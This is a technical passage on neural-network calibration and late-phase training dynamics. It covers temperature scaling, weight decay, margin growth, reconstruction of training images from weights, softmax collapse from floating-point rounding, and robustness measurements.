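Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one number T, chosen to minimise the loss on validation data. In a homogeneous network of order L, this is the same as dividing all the weights by T^(1/L). It lowered the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 16.5% to 1.3% on CIFAR-100 and from 4.6% to 0.8% on CIFAR-10. Such a large improvement from a single number suggests that most of the miscalibration came from the overall size of the logits. But dividing by T doesn't change any predicted label, so it can't correct wrong predictions caused by fitting noisy labels. Temperature scaling also relies on new data resembling the validation data, and *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites evidence that calibration gets worse when the data shift.

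Weight decay limits confidence during training by adding the penalty (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. In the one-neuron network with equal weights, input 1 and label +1, this penalty equals λq, where q is the logit. The total loss, log(1 + e^(−q)) + λq, is smallest when the probability of the wrong label is exactly λ, so with λ = 0.01 the confidence stops at 99%. The penalty gives the loss a minimum at finite weights, but the resulting confidence depends on λ and not on how often the network is right on new data, so λ needs tuning. Guo and colleagues found that calibration kept improving as they increased weight decay well beyond the point of highest accuracy, so the best λ for calibration may not be the best for accuracy. The CIFAR-10 and MNIST networks that Hein and colleagues tested on noise were all trained with weight decay, so it doesn't prevent overconfidence far from the data.

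Early stopping resembles weight decay for convex losses such as logistic regression. Wu and colleagues compared the weights after t steps of gradient descent with step size η to the weights that minimise the loss with a penalty of strength λ = 1/(ηt). The two weight vectors are never more than 45° apart, and their lengths differ by a factor of at most about 3.4. With η = 0.1, stopping after 1,000 steps roughly corresponds to λ = 0.01. Unlike temperature scaling, either method can keep a linear classifier from fitting noisy labels.

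When to stop training depends on whether temperature scaling will be applied afterwards. The epoch with the lowest validation loss is a compromise, since the calibration error may already be rising while the refinement error is still falling. Berta and colleagues recommend applying temperature scaling at every epoch and choosing the one with the lowest validation loss after the correction. In their experiments on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers, this gave a lower test loss than choosing by the uncorrected validation loss and then rescaling. It was also more consistent than choosing by validation accuracy, which Soudry and colleagues had suggested. The results were less clear on small tabular datasets. *On double-descent in uncertainty quantification in overparametrized models* (2022) similarly reports that choosing the regularisation strength by classification error and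 then applying temperature scaling gave both the best test error and very good calibration.

One could also remove the part of each gradient step that only raises confidence, which limits the size of the logits during training instead of correcting it afterwards. Berta and colleagues note that large models trained in a single pass over their data are often already well calibrated, since they have less opportunity to overfit individual examples. Fine-tuning can then make them overconfident, because it usually makes several passes over a much smaller dataset.

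## How far does the process get in real training runs?

At a constant learning rate, the normalised margin of an ordinary network rises for thousands of epochs after the network fits its data, but very slowly. Lyu and Li measured it on MNIST with a four-layer convolutional ReLU network. The network had bias terms only in its first layer, which kept it homogeneous. With stochastic gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, it fitted the training set after about 100 epochs. After 10,000 epochs, the normalised margin was still only about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. (Lyu and Li divided the margin by the product of the four layers' norms instead of ‖θ‖⁴, which makes every value at least 16 times as large.)

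In another run, they set the learning rate to α divided by the previous epoch's average loss, so that it rose as the loss fell. They multiplied α by 1.15 whenever an epoch lowered the loss. Otherwise, they divided it by 1.07 and tried again. Since α stayed above 10⁻⁹, the learning rate was at least 10⁷⁹¹ by the time the loss reached 10⁻⁸⁰⁰.

| Epoch | Training loss | Normalised margin | Test accuracy |
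|---|---|---|---|
| 38 | 10⁻¹⁰ | 5.65 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 75 | 10⁻¹⁵ | 9.50 × 10⁻⁵ | 99.3% |
| 107 | 10⁻²⁰ | 1.30 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.3% |
| 935 | 10⁻¹²⁰ | 4.61 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.2% |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸⁸² | 1.18 × 10⁻³ | 99.1% |

This run passed the final margin of the constant-rate run between epochs 107 and 935. From epoch 107 to the end, the normalised margin rose ninefold. Judging by the loss, the raw margins grew about 44-fold, from roughly 46 to 2,030. A factor of nine therefore comes from the weight vector's better direction, and a factor of about five from its greater length. Test accuracy did not improve. The margin also kept rising in a network with biases in every layer and in a VGG classifier trained on CIFAR-10.

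A computer can't store such losses directly, because 64-bit numbers lose precision below about 10⁻³⁰⁸. Lyu and Li instead computed the loss relative to its value after the previous epoch and stored only the logarithm F of that value. For an example with a margin q above 30, the logistic loss is almost exactly e^(−q), so its relative loss is e^(−q−F). If q is 2,030 and F is −2,025, the program only has to compute e^(−5). A gradient step of size α on the relative loss is also exactly the step the schedule requires.

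Lyu and Li then tested whether the larger margins made the network more robust. A training image's distance from the decision boundary is at least its normalised margin divided by a bound on how steeply the output changes with the input. They estimated the distances for the five networks in the table with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the smallest change to an image that alters its predicted label. On training images, longer training made the networks more robust to changes of length up to about 0.3. For larger changes, the last network was at best slightly more robust than the three before it, but always clearly more robust than the first. On test images, the five networks were almost equally robust to changes below 0.2, and longer training helped only against larger ones. Robustness grew less than the margin, which rose 21-fold, possibly because the output's steepness also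 changed during training.

### Recovering training images from the weights

A rising margin doesn't show that the weights are close to a KKT point. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022) found more direct evidence in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, where they used the KKT conditions to recover training images from the weights alone. Under those conditions, the weights are a combination of gradients at the training examples, so one can treat the images and the coefficients as unknowns and search for values that satisfy the equation.

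One of their networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons and was trained on 500 CIFAR-10 images to tell animals from vehicles. Each of its roughly 4.1 million weights gives one equation, while the 500 images contain only about 1.5 million pixel values. The search started from 1,000 images of random noise, half with each label. It minimised the squared difference between the two sides of the equations, with penalties for negative coefficients and for pixel values outside the allowed range.

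They trained the network for a million steps of gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.01, reducing the average loss to 4 × 10⁻⁶. In 100 searches with different settings, they recovered dozens of training images, slightly noisy but easy to recognise. The good reconstructions were all of images with margins close to the smallest. At a KKT point, only images with the smallest margin can have nonzero coefficients.

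The recovery is weaker evidence for the KKT theory than it may seem, because the equation can also hold early in training. If a linear classifier starts from zero, each gradient step adds a non-negative combination of the signed points, so w satisfies the equation from the first step on. A network can also nearly satisfy it early if its gradients ∇f change little during training. *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees* (2026) cites a similar equation for networks trained with the squared loss, when the tangent kernel at the start describes training. The failure to recover images with larger margins is therefore stronger evidence, because only the late phase drives their coefficients to zero.

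Haim and colleagues' shorter runs support this caution. After only 10,000 epochs, the average loss was 0.0039 on CIFAR-10 and 0.014 on MNIST, and the MNIST network still misclassified part of its training set. Over 500 images, these losses total about 2 and 7, well above the threshold of ln 2 in Lyu and Li's theorem. The reconstructions were still about as good as after a million epochs.

Recovery also worked after training with mini-batches and for a network with biases in all its hidden layers. But it depended on very small initial weights in the first layer. With standard initial weights, the reconstructions were worse, even for networks trained on only 10 or 50 images.

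Haim and colleagues could not fully explain why the search finds real training images, since other sets of inputs might also satisfy the equation. *Data Reconstruction* (2026) notes that there is still no guarantee that the method finds the real images. *Deconstructing Data Reconstruction* (2023) extended the method to several classes, weight decay and other losses. According to *ImpMIA* (2025), however, such attacks have worked only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple fully connected networks. They therefore provide little evidence about large models.

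Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026), in *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, adapted the equation to Adam and Muon, whose max-margin problems measure the weights differently. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 until the loss was below 10⁻⁸ and scored the 30 best reconstructions by their similarity to real training images. A score of 1 means the images are identical, and a reconstruction that scores above 0.4 counts as recognisable.

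| Optimiser | 100 training images | 500 training images |
|---|---|---|
| Stochastic gradient descent | 0.62 | 0.23 |
| Muon | 0.70 | 0.61 |
| Adam | 0.15 | 0.14 |

Habani and colleagues attribute part of the gap between gradient descent and Muon to gradient descent's slow approach to its KKT direction. Adam's KKT equation depends on the optimiser's target only through which weights are largest in absolute value and their signs, so it constrains the images much less. Adam could therefore score low even if it were close to a KKT point.

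### When rounding removes the gradient

Prieto and colleagues use the term "softmax collapse" for cases where rounding makes the computed loss exactly zero. A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so the next number it can represent after 1 is 1 + 2⁻²³, or about 1.00000012. Adding a positive number smaller than 2⁻²⁴ to 1 therefore gives 1 again.

Suppose a network has three classes, and the correct logit exceeds each of the other two by a gap g. Standard software subtracts the largest logit from all three before taking exponentials, which gives 1, e^(−g) and e^(−g). The probability of the correct class is then 1/(1 + 2e^(−g)), and the gradient of the loss with respect to the correct logit is this probability minus 1. The table compares the exact gradient with the result of carrying out these steps in 32-bit arithmetic:

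| Gap g | 2e^(−g) | Correct logit, exact gradient | Correct logit, computed gradient | Each wrong logit, computed gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.08 × 10⁻⁵ | −9.08 × 10⁻⁵ | −9.08 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 16 | 2.25 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.25 × 10⁻⁷ | −2.38 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.13 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 17 | 8.28 × 10⁻⁸ | −8.28 × 10⁻⁸ | −1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 18 | 3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.52 × 10⁻⁸ |

When the gap g is 18, the computed value of 1 + 2e^(−g) rounds to exactly 1. The computed probability is then exactly 1, the loss is exactly 0, and the correct logit gets no gradient. The wrong logits still get one because the program can store e^(−g) accurately when it doesn't add it to 1. The computed gradients therefore no longer sum to zero over the classes, as exact gradients would.

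*A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) puts the threshold at a margin of 16.6 in 32-bit arithmetic, 36.7 in 64-bit arithmetic and 5.5 in bfloat16, a 16-bit format. The paper compares the correct logit with all the wrong ones together, so a margin of 16.6 corresponds to a gap of 17.3 in the example. Plain gradient descent may take a long time to reach the threshold. The one-neuron network with equal weights needs about 5 million steps at a learning rate of 0.1 to raise its logit from 1 to 16.6. Adam can reach it much sooner because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradient.

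Prieto and colleagues showed that the collapse can stop a network from learning to generalise. They trained networks on addition modulo 113 without weight decay. When the training set was large enough, test accuracy began to rise but stopped improving once many examples had collapsed. It stopped later in 64-bit than in 32-bit arithmetic. When they trained on only 40% of the pairs, the collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all. Setting the correct class's gradient to zero by hand had much the same effect, which supports the view that the missing gradient was the cause.

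They also replaced the exponential in the softmax with StableMax, a function that grows much more slowly: x + 1 for positive logits and 1/(1 − x) for negative ones. With StableMax, networks generalised without weight decay even though their weights grew substantially, so large weights alone don't prevent generalisation. But StableMax changes the shape of the loss as well as the rounding. For two logits z and −z, the loss now falls like 1/z² instead of exponentially, and in a linear classifier a power-law tail can lead away from the max-margin direction. The comparison between 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic is therefore cleaner evidence about rounding.

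### Removing the part of the step that only scales the logits

Greater precision only delays the collapse if the logits keep growing. Prieto and colleagues therefore designed a method, ⊥Grad, that removes the part of the gradient parallel to the weights, which in a homogeneous network only scales the logits:

∇⊥ℒ = ∇ℒ − (θ·∇ℒ / ‖θ‖²) θ.

The one-neuron network starts with an output weight of 2, a hidden weight of 0.5 and a logit of 1. With infinitely small steps, ⊥Grad keeps ‖θ‖ constant and turns the weight vector until both weights are 1.46. The logit is then 2.125, the confidence is 89%, and training stops because the remaining gradient is parallel to the weights.

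With tiny steps, ⊥Grad generally moves the weights toward a direction with low loss at their current length. This need not be the max-margin direction, since the examples nearest the decision boundary dominate the loss only when the weights are large. ⊥Grad still worked well on the tasks Prieto and colleagues chose. A small transformer learning subtraction modulo 113 reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps, with no weight decay and without first overfitting. This supports their explanation that scaling up the logits causes the delay in grokking.

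The effect on calibration was smaller. Hedges (2025), in *Orthogonal Gradient Descent Improves Neural Calibration*, trained an 18-layer ResNet on a tenth of CIFAR-10 with 20 random seeds. This version of the method removed the parallel part of the gradient layer by layer, then rescaled what remained to the gradient's original length.

| Measure on test images | Gradient descent | ⊥Grad |
|---|---|---|
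| Accuracy | 75.2% | 75.3% |
| Average confidence | 92.0% | 91.4% |
| ECE | 16.8% | 16.1% |
| Loss | 1.26 | 1.19 |
| ECE after temperature scaling | 1.5% | 1.5% |

The difference in ECE could easily be due to chance (p = 0.14), while the drop in confidence is small but statistically significant. Both networks were still far too confident, and temperature scaling corrected them equally well. Both runs used weight decay and ended with nearly the same weight norm, so they are not a strong test of what ⊥Grad does when the weights would otherwise grow. The benefit was clearer on a wider ResNet with five seeds, where ECE fell from 14% to 12% and the average largest logit fell from 12.1 to 8.7.

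Hedges also proved that ⊥Grad without the rescaling ends at a point where the gradient is parallel to the weights. The proof assumes a small learning rate and a loss whose gradient changes smoothly, which excludes ReLU networks. With the rescaling, the method is not guaranteed to converge.

### Loss spikes and a repaired softmax

Softmax collapse can also make the weights grow faster than the theory predicts. Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking or Glitching?*, traced this growth to the gradients that no longer sum to zero across classes. The last layer has one row of weights per class, and each class's logit is the dot product of its row with a feature vector h. In exact arithmetic, a gradient step leaves the average row unchanged. After the collapse, only the wrong classes' rows move, so the average row drifts in the direction opposite to the average h. The earlier layers then push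 h away from the average row, which strengthens the drift. Under idealised assumptions about the features, both averages grow exponentially, whereas the weight norm under gradient flow grows only like a power of log t.

With Adam, this growth can end in a slingshot, a spike in the loss after a long stretch near zero. Adam's running measure of the gradient's size shrinks while most examples are collapsed. If the drift then brings some examples' margins back below the threshold, their gradients reappear and Adam divides them by a very small number. Liu and colleagues measured typical updates of about 10⁻⁵ before a spike and 4 × 10⁻⁴ during it, and the larger updates were enough to make the predictions almost random. Computing only the loss in 64-bit arithmetic eliminated the spikes, as did subtracting the average from the logit gradients so that they again summed to zero.

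In October 2026, Barron and colleagues fixed the calculation by computing the wrong classes' gradients first and setting the correct class's gradient to minus their sum. In the example with a gap of 18, this gives −3.05 × 10⁻⁸ instead of 0. The result stays accurate up to a margin of about 88, where the exponentials become too small for 32-bit numbers.

The repaired loss eliminated the slingshots in these experiments. On addition modulo 31 with weight decay, it raised average test accuracy from 94% to 100% in 32-bit arithmetic. In a harder task without weight decay, the standard loss produced a spike around step 1,250 that cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%. With the repaired loss, accuracy kept rising and reached 85%.

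Even with correct gradients, the margin stops growing if training combines Adam with weight decay. Adam's step is roughly g/(|g| + ε), where g is the gradient and ε is a small stabilising constant. The step keeps its full size until |g| falls to about ε, then shrinks until weight decay balances it. Since |g| is roughly proportional to e^(−m), where m is the margin, growth should stop near m = log(1/ε).

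| Stabilising constant ε | Predicted margin | Margin reached with the repaired loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁸ | 18.4 | 17.9 |
| 10⁻¹² | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 36.8 | 36.8 |

The usual value of 10⁻⁸ puts the stopping point just above 16.6, the margin at which the standard loss rounds to zero in 32-bit arithmetic, so the loss reaches zero before the margin settles. Without weight decay, the margins kept rising past these values.

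Barron and colleagues note that such extreme margins are uncommon in standard large-scale training. Collapse does occur there for some predictions. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million parameters, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens (pieces of text) in each step had a loss of exactly zero, mostly in highly predictable phrases. After 100,000 steps, the model's mean logit was 183 with a 32-bit loss and 498 with a 64-bit loss, so rounding did not explain the growth of the logits. Liu and colleagues suspect that the very unequal frequencies of tokens drive it.

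*The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) tested Barron and colleagues' repair in a language model with 28 million parameters. The repair made training more stable, but the logits still grew. Z-loss, a penalty on the logarithm of the softmax's denominator, kept them bounded.

### Robustness that appears long after accuracy

Rounding can also make a network look more robust than it is. In 2024, Humayun and colleagues reported that ReLU networks become robust to adversarial perturbations long after their accuracy has levelled off, and called this a form of grokking. Van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026) reproduced the effect in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking* and found that most of it came from a weak attack and unstable training.

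The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), changes an image in small steps that raise the loss. After softmax collapse, the gradient no longer includes the part that would lower the correct logit. Once the exponentials also become too small to store, the whole gradient is zero, and the attack can fail even if the decision boundary is close. Van den Beemt and colleagues therefore restored a usable gradient by scaling the logits down before computing the loss, so that no two differed by more than 20.

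In one experiment, four-layer networks were trained on 1,000 MNIST images and tested against attacks that could change each pixel by up to 0.06. With 32-bit arithmetic and the cross-entropy loss, the networks appeared to become robust to ordinary PGD late in training, but the scaled attack succeeded much more often. With 64-bit arithmetic, the delayed robustness did not appear. In ResNets trained on CIFAR-10, 64-bit arithmetic only postponed the apparent robustness, because the logits still grew fast enough to cause numerical collapse. The ResNets had practically no robustness to the scaled attack at either precision.

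Delayed robustness also appeared in MNIST networks trained with Adam and the squared loss, which has no softmax to collapse. It arose there because Adam divided by very small gradients, making its steps too large. This destabilised training and left many neurons inactive on all the data. Raising Adam's stabilising constant from 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁴ prevented this.

Some of the 32-bit MNIST networks kept a little robustness even against the stronger attacks. Van den Beemt and colleagues suggest that still stronger attacks might overcome it, or that the loss spikes may have had a slight regularising effect. Lyu and Li's robustness measurements are less exposed to this problem because the Carlini–Wagner attack uses the logits instead of the cross-entropy loss. But it also gives only an upper limit on the distance to the boundary, since a better attack might find a smaller change that crosses it.
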